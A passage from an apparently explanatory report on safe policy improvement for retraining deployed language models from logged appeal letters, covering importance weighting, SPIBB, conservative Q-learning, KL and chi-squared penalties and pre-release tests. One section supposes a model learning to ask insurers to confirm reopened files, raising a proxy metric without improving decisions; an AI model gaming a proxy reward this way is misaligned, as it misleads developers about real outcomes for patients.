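Since letters almost never repeat, the usual remedy is to count similar ones together. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses a version of this for a simulated helicopter, whose exact position and speed never recur. A past use of an action counts as nearly 1 if the helicopter was in almost the same state, and its weight falls to zero as the states become less similar. Sharma and colleagues count every past example within a fixed radius. A larger radius includes more examples, which makes the estimate less variable but more biased, because the examples are less alike.

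For letters, the natural groups are strategies such as A, B and C. The weight of a group is its total probability under the new model divided by its total under the baseline, and it stays small even when the weights of single letters are enormous. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage similarly, by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce any one of the best responses to a prompt, so the exact wording doesn't matter.

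Grouping gives the right answer if all letters in a group have the same expected outcome, or if the new model keeps the same mix within the group. Suppose a classifier groups B and C as "procedural arguments" because both cite clauses and dates. In COMMON this group has 3,000 letters and a win rate of 46.5%, which looks like strong evidence. A new model also uses procedural arguments in 30% of appeals, but half of them now exploit the deadline. The group's weight is 1, as if the model had not changed, so the developer predicts a win rate of 0.4195. The real win rate is 0.4825, but the true value has fallen from 0.4005 to 0.1975.

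Statistical checks on the log would not reveal this bias, and the unexpected results after release would look like good news. Splitting the group would help, but only if the developer knows which difference matters. Similarly worded letters may succeed for different reasons, so it would be better to sort them by why the insurer paid than by vocabulary.

### What the log must contain

The developer needs the probability with which the sampler chose each token and should store it during sampling, because recomputing it later gives different numbers. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which the sampler chooses among the K most likely tokens, while the training software recalculates probabilities over the full vocabulary. Each recalculated probability equals the sampler's probability multiplied by the K tokens' combined share of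 the full distribution. If that share is 99% at every step, the recalculated probability of a 500-token letter is about 150 times too small, and the importance weight is about 150 times too large. Even without truncation, serving and training software give different probabilities to the same tokens, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) describes.

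Each record should also include the model version. At Cursor's fastest pace, a week's log could mix the output of 34 checkpoints, and the correct weight for a response depends on which checkpoint generated it.

The logged context must include everything the model saw, such as hidden instructions, retrieved documents and tool results. Conversations should stay whole. Che's survey of theoretical results includes a case in which even all-policy coverage allows efficient learning from complete episodes but not from isolated steps.

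### How a complete-looking log misleads

A language model has one advantage over a doctor or a manager as a source of data, because its response depends only on its input and random sampling. If the developer logs the whole input, no hidden cause can have affected both the response and the outcome.

That advantage disappears when people choose among the model's drafts. Suppose that half of all claims are strong and win 60% of the time, while the other half are weak and win 20%, whichever strategy the letter uses. Staff read a medical file that isn't in the log, and send a type B letter for 80% of strong claims and 20% of weak ones. The log then shows a win rate of 52% for B and 28% for A, but a model that always used B would win 40%, as before. Because of this confounding, a larger log would make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

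Missing feedback can mislead in a similar way. If patients report 80% of wins and 40% of losses, a true win rate of 41.5% is recorded as 59%. If a new model's writing makes patients who lose less likely to report back, and they report only 20% of losses, the recorded rate rises to 74% even though the true rate hasn't changed. The developer should record "no answer" as a separate value instead of dropping the case or counting it as a loss. Following up a random sample of the unanswered cases would then show how far the recorded rate is from the true one.

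Outcomes can also arrive too late. If insurers take three months to decide, a developer might train on an early substitute, such as whether the insurer reopened the file within a week. Under the baseline, reopened files may well get favorable decisions more often. But a new model could learn to end every letter by asking the insurer to confirm that the file is open again, which would raise the reopening rate without changing the decisions. The developer can estimate how reopening relates to final decisions only from the baseline's letters, so it needs to keep collecting final decisions and check whether the relationship holds for the new model.

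### When the baseline must be estimated

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the baseline's probabilities because the responses came from people, an outside supplier that returns only text, or an old model it has since deleted. The developer then has to estimate the baseline from the same log.

Simão and colleagues proved that a safe policy improvement guarantee survives this, with a larger permitted loss. If a method guarantees a loss of at most ζ with the true baseline, then with one estimated from frequencies in the log it guarantees at most

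ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (3|X||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2N ).

Here R_max is the largest reward, |X| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and N is the number of complete episodes. The permitted probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. No setting of the algorithm can reduce the extra term. Otherwise, as they point out, one could take an empty dataset, pretend an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

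The extra term is large for the appeals example. With one kind of case, three strategies, 10,000 appeals and δ′ = 0.01, it is 0.074, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 550,000 appeals. With a hundred kinds of case it is 0.43, which exceeds RARE's win rate, so a model that never won could still satisfy the guarantee.

Results can be much better than this worst case, at least when data are plentiful. Simão and colleagues tested Laroche and colleagues' rule, which copies the baseline where data are scarce, on 1,000 helicopter datasets of each size. The table shows the share of trained policies that beat the true baseline's average.

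| Baseline given to the algorithm | 3,000 logged steps | 10,000 logged steps |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| Neural network's estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Estimate from similar states | 51.4% | 93.0% |

With the larger datasets, estimating the baseline lowered performance by a few percentage points. With the smaller ones, the method did little better than chance. A softer version of the rule did better with the smaller datasets, at 76% and 78.5%. On small random problems with countable states, estimated baselines gave slightly better average results than the true one. Sharma and colleagues, in contrast, found that the original rule did significantly worse when they had to estimate the baseline. A developer that runs its own model can avoid having to estimate the baseline by saving the probabilities.

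### Actions that the baseline has never tried

Under all these conditions, a developer can learn safely about an action from a log only if the baseline has already taken it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports the formal version of this limit, which is that no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the baseline if the best policy's ratio to the baseline is infinite.

Training with fresh samples eases the problem less than one might expect. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Clay and colleagues found that models can learn behavior they almost never show at first if the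 reward gives partial credit for coming close, but an appeal that is either won or lost gives no partial credit. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that with such all-or-nothing rewards, a large improvement on the starting model can require exponentially many trials in the worst case.

The evidence on what ordinary training adds is consistent with this. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the common finding that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their starting models when each gets a few attempts, but that the starting models often catch up when each gets many. Much of the gain apparently comes from succeeding more often at tasks the starting model could already sometimes do.

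Training can also make good responses rarer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, but basic policy-gradient training drives that response's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. The training raises a response's score in proportion to how common the response is, so a common, fairly good response can crowd out a rarer, better one. A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this. In a deployment loop, the next log would contain hardly any examples of the best response, even though the average measured outcome had improved.

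The developer can gather new evidence by having the baseline try an unfamiliar strategy on a random share of appeals. At worst, the strategy loses every time and the overall win rate falls by that share times 0.415. A permitted loss of ζ = 0.01 therefore allows a share of 2.4%, or about 240 appeals in 10,000, which is enough to estimate the new strategy's win rate to within about six percentage points. However, the guarantee covers only the average win rate, and the patients behind those 240 appeals bear all the risk.

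Such an experiment measures only the outcome in the log. COMMON's log amounts to such an experiment on Strategy C, and its hundred or so deadline appeals are good evidence that the strategy wins about 90% of the time. A method that considers only coverage and win rates would therefore favor using C more often. With RARE's log, a cautious method would not increase its use of C, but only because the log contains too few examples.

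## Training a policy that stays close to the baseline where data are thin

Suppose RARE's log contains only one deadline appeal, which won. Strategy C then has a recorded win rate of 100%, and a learner that chose the strategy with the best record would use C for every appeal. Switching to C would raise the win rate in this case, because C's true win rate is 90%. But a strategy with a true win rate of 10% would have a 10% chance of producing the same record, and the learner would then switch to that strategy too.

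Safe policy improvement methods keep the policy close to the baseline during training where data are thin. The method with the clearest guarantee counts examples. Methods for neural networks usually cannot count examples, so they lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions or penalize distance from the baseline.

### Copying the baseline's rare actions

Laroche and colleagues call their method safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The developer sets a threshold N∧ and lists every pair of situation and action that appears fewer than N∧ times in the log. For these pairs, the new policy copies the baseline's probability exactly. In each situation, it gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N∧ times.

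With a threshold of 50, only C is under-observed in RARE. It keeps its 0.01%, and B, which almost always has a better record than A in a log of this size, takes the other 99.99%. The win rate rises from 0.415 to 0.450, and the true value from 0.4149 to 0.4499. (In COMMON, C would pass the threshold.)

It may seem odd to keep using an action about which the developer knows almost nothing. But when each prompt stands alone, the difference between the two policies is

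J(π_new) − J(π_baseline) = Σ (π_new(a) − π_baseline(a)) · r(a),

where r(a) is the true win rate of strategy a. A strategy with the same probability in both policies adds zero to this sum, whatever its win rate. In RARE the gain is 0.70 × (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.035, and C has no effect on it.

A guarantee follows in two steps. Let |X| be the number of kinds of case and |A| the number of strategies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, every win rate based on at least N∧ appeals is within

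t = √( ln(2|X||A|/δ) / 2N∧ )

of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. Even if the new policy moves all of the baseline's probability elsewhere, these errors can distort the estimated gain by at most 2t. The estimated gain is never negative, because SPIBB chooses the best-looking policy among those that copy the rare actions, and the baseline is one of them. The true loss is therefore at most 2t.

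### The theorem for several steps

Laroche and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 2, which also covers conversations and other problems with several steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ) ) − (estimated gain).

V_max is the largest possible total reward. The estimated gain is the difference between the two policies' values in an environment model built from the log's frequencies.

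This loss is larger than 2t partly because an action now has uncertain consequences as well as an uncertain reward. If the action can lead to any of |X| situations, the proof has to bound the error for each of their 2^|X| subsets. Errors also accumulate over time. An error of ε in the modeled environment can shift a policy's value by up to 2εV_max/(1 − γ), and the proof allows for this shift in both the new policy's value and the baseline's.

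The rare actions need more care here because the new policy still takes them sometimes, and the model of what follows may be badly wrong. Laroche and colleagues treat a well-observed action, together with any rare actions that follow it before the policy's next free choice, as one long action. Because the baseline produced the log, the log contains at least N∧ real examples of how each long action turned out, and the proof needs no separate estimate for the rare steps. The proof does require that the log come from the baseline.

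### How many examples the proofs require

Setting the estimated gain to zero and solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ).

With ζ = δ = 0.05, three strategies, outcomes between 0 and 1, no later steps (γ = 0), and one kind of case, the threshold is about 70,000 examples. B makes up 30% of RARE's appeals, so the developer would need a log of about 234,000 appeals for B to reach it. If there are instead 1,000 equally common kinds of case, the threshold is 9.0 million examples of a strategy in each kind, and the log would need about 30 billion appeals in all.

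An older result, which Laroche and colleagues take from Petrik and colleagues, has 8 in place of 32, which lowers the thresholds to about 17,500 and 2.3 million. But it requires that many examples of every action in every situation, and RARE would produce 17,500 examples of C only after about 175 million appeals. SPIBB needs more examples of each action it may favor, but it needs no examples of the other actions.

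*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes most of the extra data required when there are many situations. Its proof replaces an action that can lead to many situations with a chain of yes-or-no steps. The first step determines whether the action leads to the first situation. If it doesn't, the next step determines whether it leads to the second, and so on. Each step has only two outcomes, so the factor 2^|X| disappears, and the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of situations. The algorithm itself doesn't change.

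The table compares the two thresholds with the one from the direct argument for single responses, which is N∧ = 2 ln(2|X||A|/δ)/ζ².

| Examples needed per strategy in each kind of case | One kind | 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB's theorem | 70,000 | 9.0 million |
| Yes-or-no version | 93,000 | 270,000 |
| Direct argument, single responses only | 3,800 | 9,400 |

Much of the theorem's data requirement therefore comes from its generality. Laroche and colleagues also suspect, but have not proved, that they could halve the main term of ζ, which would cut their threshold to a quarter of its current value.

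With the threshold of 50, Theorem 2 permits a loss of up to 1.84 on an outcome that cannot exceed 1, so it guarantees nothing. But RARE's log has about 3,000 examples of B, so a threshold of 2,900 would normally give the same policy. The permitted loss is then up to 0.21 under Theorem 2 and up to 0.02 under the direct argument. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 0.02 to 0.05, so the log contains good evidence of an improvement even though neither guarantee rules out a loss.

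For problems with many steps, the guarantees require too much data to be practical. With 100 situations, four actions, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, even the best bound from Wienhöft and colleagues requires more than 10 million examples of each situation-action pair, which they call infeasible in practice. Like Laroche and colleagues, they therefore choose the threshold by experiment. On a small grid puzzle, their tighter bound allowed SPIBB to start improving on the baseline with about half as much data for the same theoretical loss.

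### Experiments with small thresholds

Laroche and colleagues tested thresholds mostly between 5 and 100. In their first experiment, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. At each step, it has a 75% chance of moving in the direction it chose, a 20% chance of moving to one side or the other and a 5% chance of moving backwards. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by 0.95 per step. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6.

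They generated logs of 10 to 10,000 trips, trained a policy on each with several algorithms, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times so that they could report the average score of the worst 1% of trained policies as well as the overall average. Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of policies scored very badly, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log contains them only once or twice, and the learner sometimes chose its whole route because of one lucky example. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 was safe and came close to the best possible score on large logs. At that threshold, Theorem 2 allows a loss of more than 100, although no policy in this problem can score above 1.

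The rival methods had other weaknesses. One chose the policy with the best worst-case performance, so the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went for the goal. Another subtracted a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. It did well with a penalty of 0.003, but at 0.004 the agent also avoided the goal, and at 0.002 the method behaved almost like ordinary reinforcement learning.

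The second experiment used randomly generated environments with 50 situations (25 according to the paper's appendix) and four actions, each of which could lead to four situations. Laroche and colleagues built baselines at nine levels of quality between random behavior and the best policy. With the worst baselines, ordinary learning did best, even in its worst 1% of runs, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. With the best baselines, only SPIBB and a variant of it were approximately safe. Laroche and colleagues count a loss of half the distance between the baseline and the best policy as good performance, but that distance is small when the baseline is this good.

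A deployed language model is presumably closer to the good baselines than to the random ones, so this result favors using SPIBB when developers repeatedly retrain their models. The experiments measured performance by the true reward in unchanging environments.

### Looser rules for rare actions

The variant lets the new policy lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with one situation and four actions:

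| Estimated value | Enough examples? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The variant drops the first action because its few examples went badly, which may have been bad luck. The action's unknown value then no longer cancels out of the comparison with the baseline, so the proof fails. Yet in most of the experiments the variant was safer and better than the original. Laroche and colleagues explain that a baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action it rarely takes is probably a poor one. When they collected the logs with random behavior instead, the original did slightly better. They also warn that the variant may be a poor choice when training repeats on successive logs, since it can stop trying actions that are worth collecting more data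 on.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. In every situation the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(a) · |π_new(a) − π_baseline(a)| ≤ ε,

where e(a) is the possible error in the estimated value of action a and shrinks with the square root of its count. Moving probability between well-known actions uses little of the budget, and moving it to a rare action uses a lot.

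In RARE, with δ = 0.05, the errors are 0.037 for A, 0.057 for B and 3.1 for C. Moving all of A's probability to B uses 0.065 of the budget ε. If ε is 0.1, the rest would allow the algorithm to raise C's probability to just over 1%. It would do this if C's one recorded appeal had won, so one lucky result would multiply the use of C by more than a hundred. The guarantee would still hold, because it permits a loss of up to ε in this single-step case, but SPIBB would have left C's probability unchanged.

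For decisions over several steps, Nadjahi and colleagues prove a simple guarantee only for policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every situation, judged by the baseline's estimated values. Their more general theorem assumes that uncertainty does not grow much from one step to the next. With γ = 0.95, the average error over the baseline's next actions may be at most about 5% larger than the error for the current action. An opening reply that is common in the data but leads to rare conversations would break this assumption, and Wienhöft and colleagues report that the assumption rarely holds. Even so, the soft version outperformed the original in both average score and safety in Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments on a grid and a navigation task.

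### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

A neural network can estimate the value of any letter, including letters unlike any in the log. Some of these estimates will be too high by chance, and a policy trained to maximize them will learn to produce those letters.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counteract this by adding a term to the training loss of the value network Q:

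α · ( average of Q over the new policy's actions − average of Q over the baseline's actions ).

Minimizing this term lowers the estimates for actions that the new policy takes more often than the baseline does and raises them for actions it takes less often. When each prompt is treated separately, the resulting estimate for an action is its average recorded reward minus α(w − 1), where w is the action's importance weight. The average reduction over actions drawn from the new policy is α times that policy's chi-squared divergence from the baseline.

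Suppose that α is 0.001 and that the recorded win rates in RARE happen to equal the true ones. A policy that uses A in 30% of appeals, B in 60% and C in 10% has a win rate of 0.48, but the method scores it at 0.38. A policy that always uses B has a win rate of 0.45 and a score of 0.448, so training selects it.

Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the estimated value of the new policy does not exceed its true value in any logged situation. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. The basic proof assumes that every pair of situation and action has its own table entry, and that the log includes every action in every logged situation. They extend the result to neural networks using an idealized theory of very wide networks, but a log of letters would still lack almost every possible letter. They also derive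 an improvement guarantee from these low estimates. In tests on simulated control tasks and video games, the method often earned two to five times the final reward of earlier offline methods.

In *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) lower the values of unfamiliar situations instead of unfamiliar actions. They train a model to predict what happens next, use it to generate situations just outside the log, and penalize those. Their theorem has the same form as SPIBB's: a sampling-error term minus the estimated gain. The sampling error grows with the square root of the average importance weight, which in RARE is about 1.8 for always using B and about 10 for the policy that uses C in 10% of appeals. They tested the method on simulated robots. For a support agent, the prediction model would have to generate the customers' replies.

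Sharma and colleagues constructed cases in which such caution goes wrong. In one, the agent has ten actions: a mediocre one that the baseline usually takes, the best one, and eight terrible ones that are hard to recognize from the data. Conservative Q-learning stays with the mediocre action if the penalty is strong, and may take a terrible action if the penalty is weak. The penalty depends on how an action's probability compares with the baseline's, not on how many examples the log contains. If RARE's log grew to 10 million appeals, it would contain about 1,000 examples of C, but the penalty on C would stay the same unless the developer reduced α.

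In Sharma and colleagues' other example, which resembles a conversation, one opening action leads to many different situations, each rare in the log but nearly all good. The log contains plenty of evidence that the opening works, but a method that penalizes every rarely visited situation still avoids it. In support conversations, almost every transcript is unique after a few turns, so such a method could penalize nearly any new opening. Sharma and colleagues instead count examples only where the policy would change, and use the recorded results of everything that followed. Their guarantee depends on the threshold set for that count, but not on the number of situations or actions.

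The uncertainty in an estimate can also set the size of its penalty. *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) scores each action by its average estimate minus a multiple of the estimate's standard deviation, and adds a KL penalty for leaving the logged behavior. Suppose every win rate is equally plausible before any data arrive. After one win in one appeal, the estimate for C is 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 0.20, compared with 0.43 for B.

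### KL and chi-squared penalties

Developers of language models usually penalize distance from a reference model directly. They train a reward model r̂ on human judgements or outcomes, then train the policy to maximize its average r̂ minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. If the reference is the baseline, the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's baseline probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β). When β is small, slightly overestimating a response's reward can therefore greatly increase its probability.

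Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak to protect against errors in the reward model, and that chi-squared divergence is the right measure. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the baseline's responses is ε, its average error on the new policy's responses is

E_new[|error|] = E_baseline[w · |error|] ≤ √(E_baseline[w²]) · ε = ε√(1 + χ²).

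Limiting the chi-squared divergence limits how much errors in the reward model can harm the new policy. A KL limit does not give this protection, because a few very large importance weights barely increase the KL divergence.

The χPO algorithm combines the two penalties. The best policy then gives each response a weight w that satisfies w + ln w = (r̂ − Z)/β, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. When w is large, it grows roughly in proportion to r̂/β instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the largest possible weight is about 11, compared with 22,000 for KL alone.

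The table applies both penalties to a RARE log in which C's single appeal won. The reward estimates are 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 1 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 29.99% | 0.01% |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 57% | 40% | 3.3% |
| KL, β = 0.05 | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.05 | 59% | 41% | 0.10% |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 16% | 83% | 0.55% |
| SPIBB, threshold 50 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

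No value of β makes the KL policy use B in much more than 40% of appeals, because C overtakes B when the penalty is weaker. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a constructed problem with four actions, two of them so rare that both may be missing from the data. If both are missing and β is small, the KL method can move most of its probability to the wrong one, making every response in the data less likely. If β is large, the method improves too little. Adding a term that rewards imitating the baseline's responses, a remedy other researchers had proposed, does not help in this problem.

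The reference must stay fixed at the policy that produced the log. Some training methods instead penalize distance from the policy's previous version. Nadjahi and colleagues point out that on a fixed log, many small updates with this penalty eventually produce the same policy as training without one.

### What the chi-squared guarantee assumes

χPO learns from n pairs of responses, with a record of which one a judge preferred. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, its shortfall against any comparison policy π* is at most

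V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C · ln(|Π|/δ) / n ).

C is the comparison policy's average importance weight, R_max is the largest reward, and |Π| is the number of policies training could produce. V_max here is an upper bound on the range of the rewards those policies imply. If π* is the baseline, then C = 1, and the result guarantees safe policy improvement with ζ equal to this expression.

The theorem assumes that both responses in a pair come from the baseline, that the chance of preferring one depends only on the difference in their true rewards, as given by the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network can represent the ideal policy for the chosen penalty. The guarantee concerns the reward behind the judges' preferences, so it covers errors from having too little data but not from choosing the wrong objective. A deployment log usually contains one response per prompt and an outcome, so a developer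 would use the paper's related method, which fits a reward model and then trains the policy against it with a chi-squared penalty.

For a large model, the bound is as loose as SPIBB's. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 89 billion. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2 and ζ = 0.05, and ignoring the constant factor, n would have to be nearly 10¹⁶ pairs. Counting every setting as a separate policy is crude, and a finer count might give a much smaller number. The theory's default β also depends on ln|Π|. With a million pairs, β would be about 4,400, which would leave the model practically unchanged.

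### Use on language models

KL penalties are common in language model training. χPO modifies DPO, a KL method, by replacing ln w with w + ln w, which takes one line of code, and by limiting extreme values. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on the TL;DR summarization benchmark.

The papers on the other methods report much smaller tests. Laroche and colleagues tested a neural version of SPIBB on a simulated helicopter. Their network had about 8,800 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as an 8-billion-parameter model. Trained on 10,000 to 30,000 logged steps, it beat the baseline on average when the threshold was at least 1, and in its worst 10% of runs when the threshold was at least 8. The same network without SPIBB did significantly worse than the baseline. Chatterjee's 2026 experiment used 3,030 logged steps and a simulated pole-balancing task.

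Text length is a problem for the chi-squared penalty in particular, because w is the weight of a whole response. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, χPO's limit applies once the preferred letter is about 18 times as likely as under the baseline, if the rejected letter's probability has not changed. A 500-token letter reaches that limit when each token's probability rises by an average of only 0.6%. Beyond that point, the pair no longer influences training. A smaller β postpones the limit but also weakens the protection.

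Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from the data, because the best β depends on the true values of the policies. In practice, a developer would train models with several settings of β and compare them on held-out data.

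## Testing a candidate before release

Besides choosing β, a developer can use held-out data to decide whether to release a new model. This gives a second route to a guarantee. The developer trains a candidate by any method, estimates its value on data not used in training, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. The developer releases the candidate only if the result is above the floor, J(π_baseline) − ζ. Otherwise the baseline stays in use.

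The proof covers only the test. This matters most for large models, because χPO's bound has to hold for every policy that training could produce, which requires an enormous amount of data when the network is large. The test's guarantee has to hold for only one policy, fixed before the developer looks at the test data, so the amount of data needed does not depend on the size of the network.

### From the log to a lower bound

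Thomas and colleagues test the candidate on the four fifths of the log that they held back from training. These data show what happened when the baseline acted, so the test multiplies each outcome by its importance weight w:

X = w · r(x, y).

The average of X is an unbiased estimate of J(π_new), because weighting the baseline's responses by w gives the same expected value as sampling from the new policy. For a candidate that always uses B in RARE, each winning appeal that used B counts as 1/0.2999, or 3.33, and every other appeal counts as 0. A typical test set of 8,000 appeals contains about 1,080 wins for B, so the estimate is about 1,080 × 3.33/8,000 = 0.45.

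This average becomes erratic for long texts because their weights can be very large. Actions that the candidate takes but the baseline never takes add nothing to the average. If outcomes cannot be negative, this makes the estimate too low, so the test errs towards rejecting the candidate.

An average can also be high by luck, so the test needs a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute one. The first is a concentration inequality, which caps every X at some value c:

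average of min(X, c) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)) − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/m).

Here m is the number of test cases and s is the standard deviation of the capped values. Capping lowers the estimate, which is the safe direction, and stops a few huge weights from dominating it. A twentieth of the test data is used only to choose c. The second way is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. The third, the bootstrap, resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies.

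Only the concentration inequality avoids false assumptions, but it needs a wide margin to do so. Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a skewed distribution similar to that of importance-weighted outcomes and computed 95% lower bounds in 100,000 trials. The concentration inequality's bound was never wrong. The t-test was too cautious on small samples and approached the permitted 5% error rate on large ones, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm "safe" if it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" if it uses the t-test or the bootstrap.

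When searching for a candidate, Thomas and colleagues use the training fifth of the data to predict the lower bound each policy would get in the test. They choose the policy with the best predicted performance among those they expect to pass. With little data, this search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training fifth but fail the test, so they mix the candidate with the baseline. In an equal mixture, an action that the baseline takes 40% of the time can only move to between 20% and 70%. On a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, choosing the mixture by cross-validation cut the data needed for a first improvement from 900 recorded attempts to 400 when the test used the concentration inequality.

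### Certifying strategy B

Suppose that the training data from RARE lead to a candidate that always uses B. Its true win rate is 0.45 and the baseline's is 0.415, a gap of 0.03496 before rounding. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues give in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is at least

average − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/2m),

where every value lies between a and b. To certify the candidate with ζ = 0, this margin must be no larger than the gap, so

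m = (b − a)² ln(1/δ)/(2 × 0.03496²).

If the developer serves the candidate to real patients, each outcome is 0 or 1, so b − a is 1. With δ = 0.05, the test needs about 1,230 appeals. If the developer uses the log instead, the weighted outcomes range from 0 to 3.33, so the required number of appeals, m, is 3.33² times as large, or about 13,600.

Both figures assume the baseline's win rate is known. The logged test doesn't need this assumption, because the developer can average (w − 1) · r, which estimates the gain over the baseline directly. These values run from −1 to 2.33, so the range is still 3.33 and the test still needs 13,600 appeals. If the baseline's win rate is unknown, a live test has to measure both models and needs about 2,450 appeals for each.

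At these sizes the candidate passes only about half the time, because its average is as likely to fall below 0.45 as above it. A 90% chance of passing requires about 25,000 logged appeals, or 2,800 live ones if the baseline's rate is known. The developer has 8,000 of its 10,000 logged appeals left for the test, so whether the candidate passes depends largely on the choice of bound.

| Lower bound | Margin with 8,000 appeals | Chance that B passes | Appeals for an even chance |
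|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.046 | 20% | 13,600 |
| Concentration inequality, no cap | 0.038 | 40% | 9,400 |
| t-test | 0.021 | 86% | 2,900 |

The t-test's assumption carries little risk here because no weight exceeds 3.33 and the sample is large. It would be much riskier for a candidate that relied on C, which has weights in the thousands.

The developer could also use a simpler estimate. The weighted average varies partly because the number of B appeals in the test set varies, which doesn't depend on how good B is. Because the baseline in this example chooses its strategy at random, the developer could ignore the weights and use only the win rate of the held-out B appeals. About 1,230 of them would be enough, and a log of 4,100 appeals contains that many. The weights are harder to avoid with real letters, which differ from case to case.

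The gap between logged and live tests is far wider for a candidate that always uses C. A weight of 10,000 raises the requirement to about 640 million logged appeals. In a live test of five appeals, the candidate would pass by winning all five, which happens 59% of the time and gives a Hoeffding lower bound of 0.453. A short live trial therefore removes the protection that the scarcity of C in RARE's log provides.

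### Why the test set works only once

If a developer tests two candidates on the same data and releases whichever passes, the chance of a bad release can be as high as 2δ, because either test can wrongly pass a bad candidate. With 20 candidates that are all slightly worse than the floor, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64% if the results are independent. The upper bound without assuming independence is 20 × 5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Choosing the candidate with the highest score makes this worse, because that candidate was usually lucky.

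If the developer fixes all k candidates in advance, testing each at δ/k keeps the total risk below δ. This changes ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's formula to ln(k/δ), so testing 20 candidates at δ = 0.05 requires only twice as much data as testing one, or about 27,300 logged appeals.

The correction is no longer valid when test results influence the next candidate. Suppose a candidate fails the test, and an engineer reads the appeals it handled badly and retrains to fix them. The next candidate now depends on the test data, so it may do well on those appeals because of their peculiarities. The correction would have to count every model the engineer might have built after seeing different results.

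Thomas and colleagues face this problem in the version of their algorithm that runs repeatedly. One variant empties the test set whenever it accepts a new policy, which avoids bias from reusing test data but leaves little data for the next test. They prefer a variant that keeps the old test data, although those data have influenced which policy collected the newer data and therefore which candidate comes next. They expect this bias to be small compared with the slack in the concentration inequality. That is plausible for their bound, but the t-test has much less slack to offset the bias.

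### Limits on harmful behavior

The same design works for requirements other than average performance. Thomas and others generalized it in 2019 as the Seldonian framework. The user writes a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must satisfy

P( g(model returned) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Setting g to J(π_baseline) − ζ − J(π_new) gives safe policy improvement. A Seldonian algorithm typically splits the data, selects a candidate on one part, and uses the other part to compute an upper bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable by definition. That definition is reasonable for safe policy improvement, because keeping the baseline in place meets the requirement, but it is less reassuring for a limit on harm, which the baseline may also exceed.

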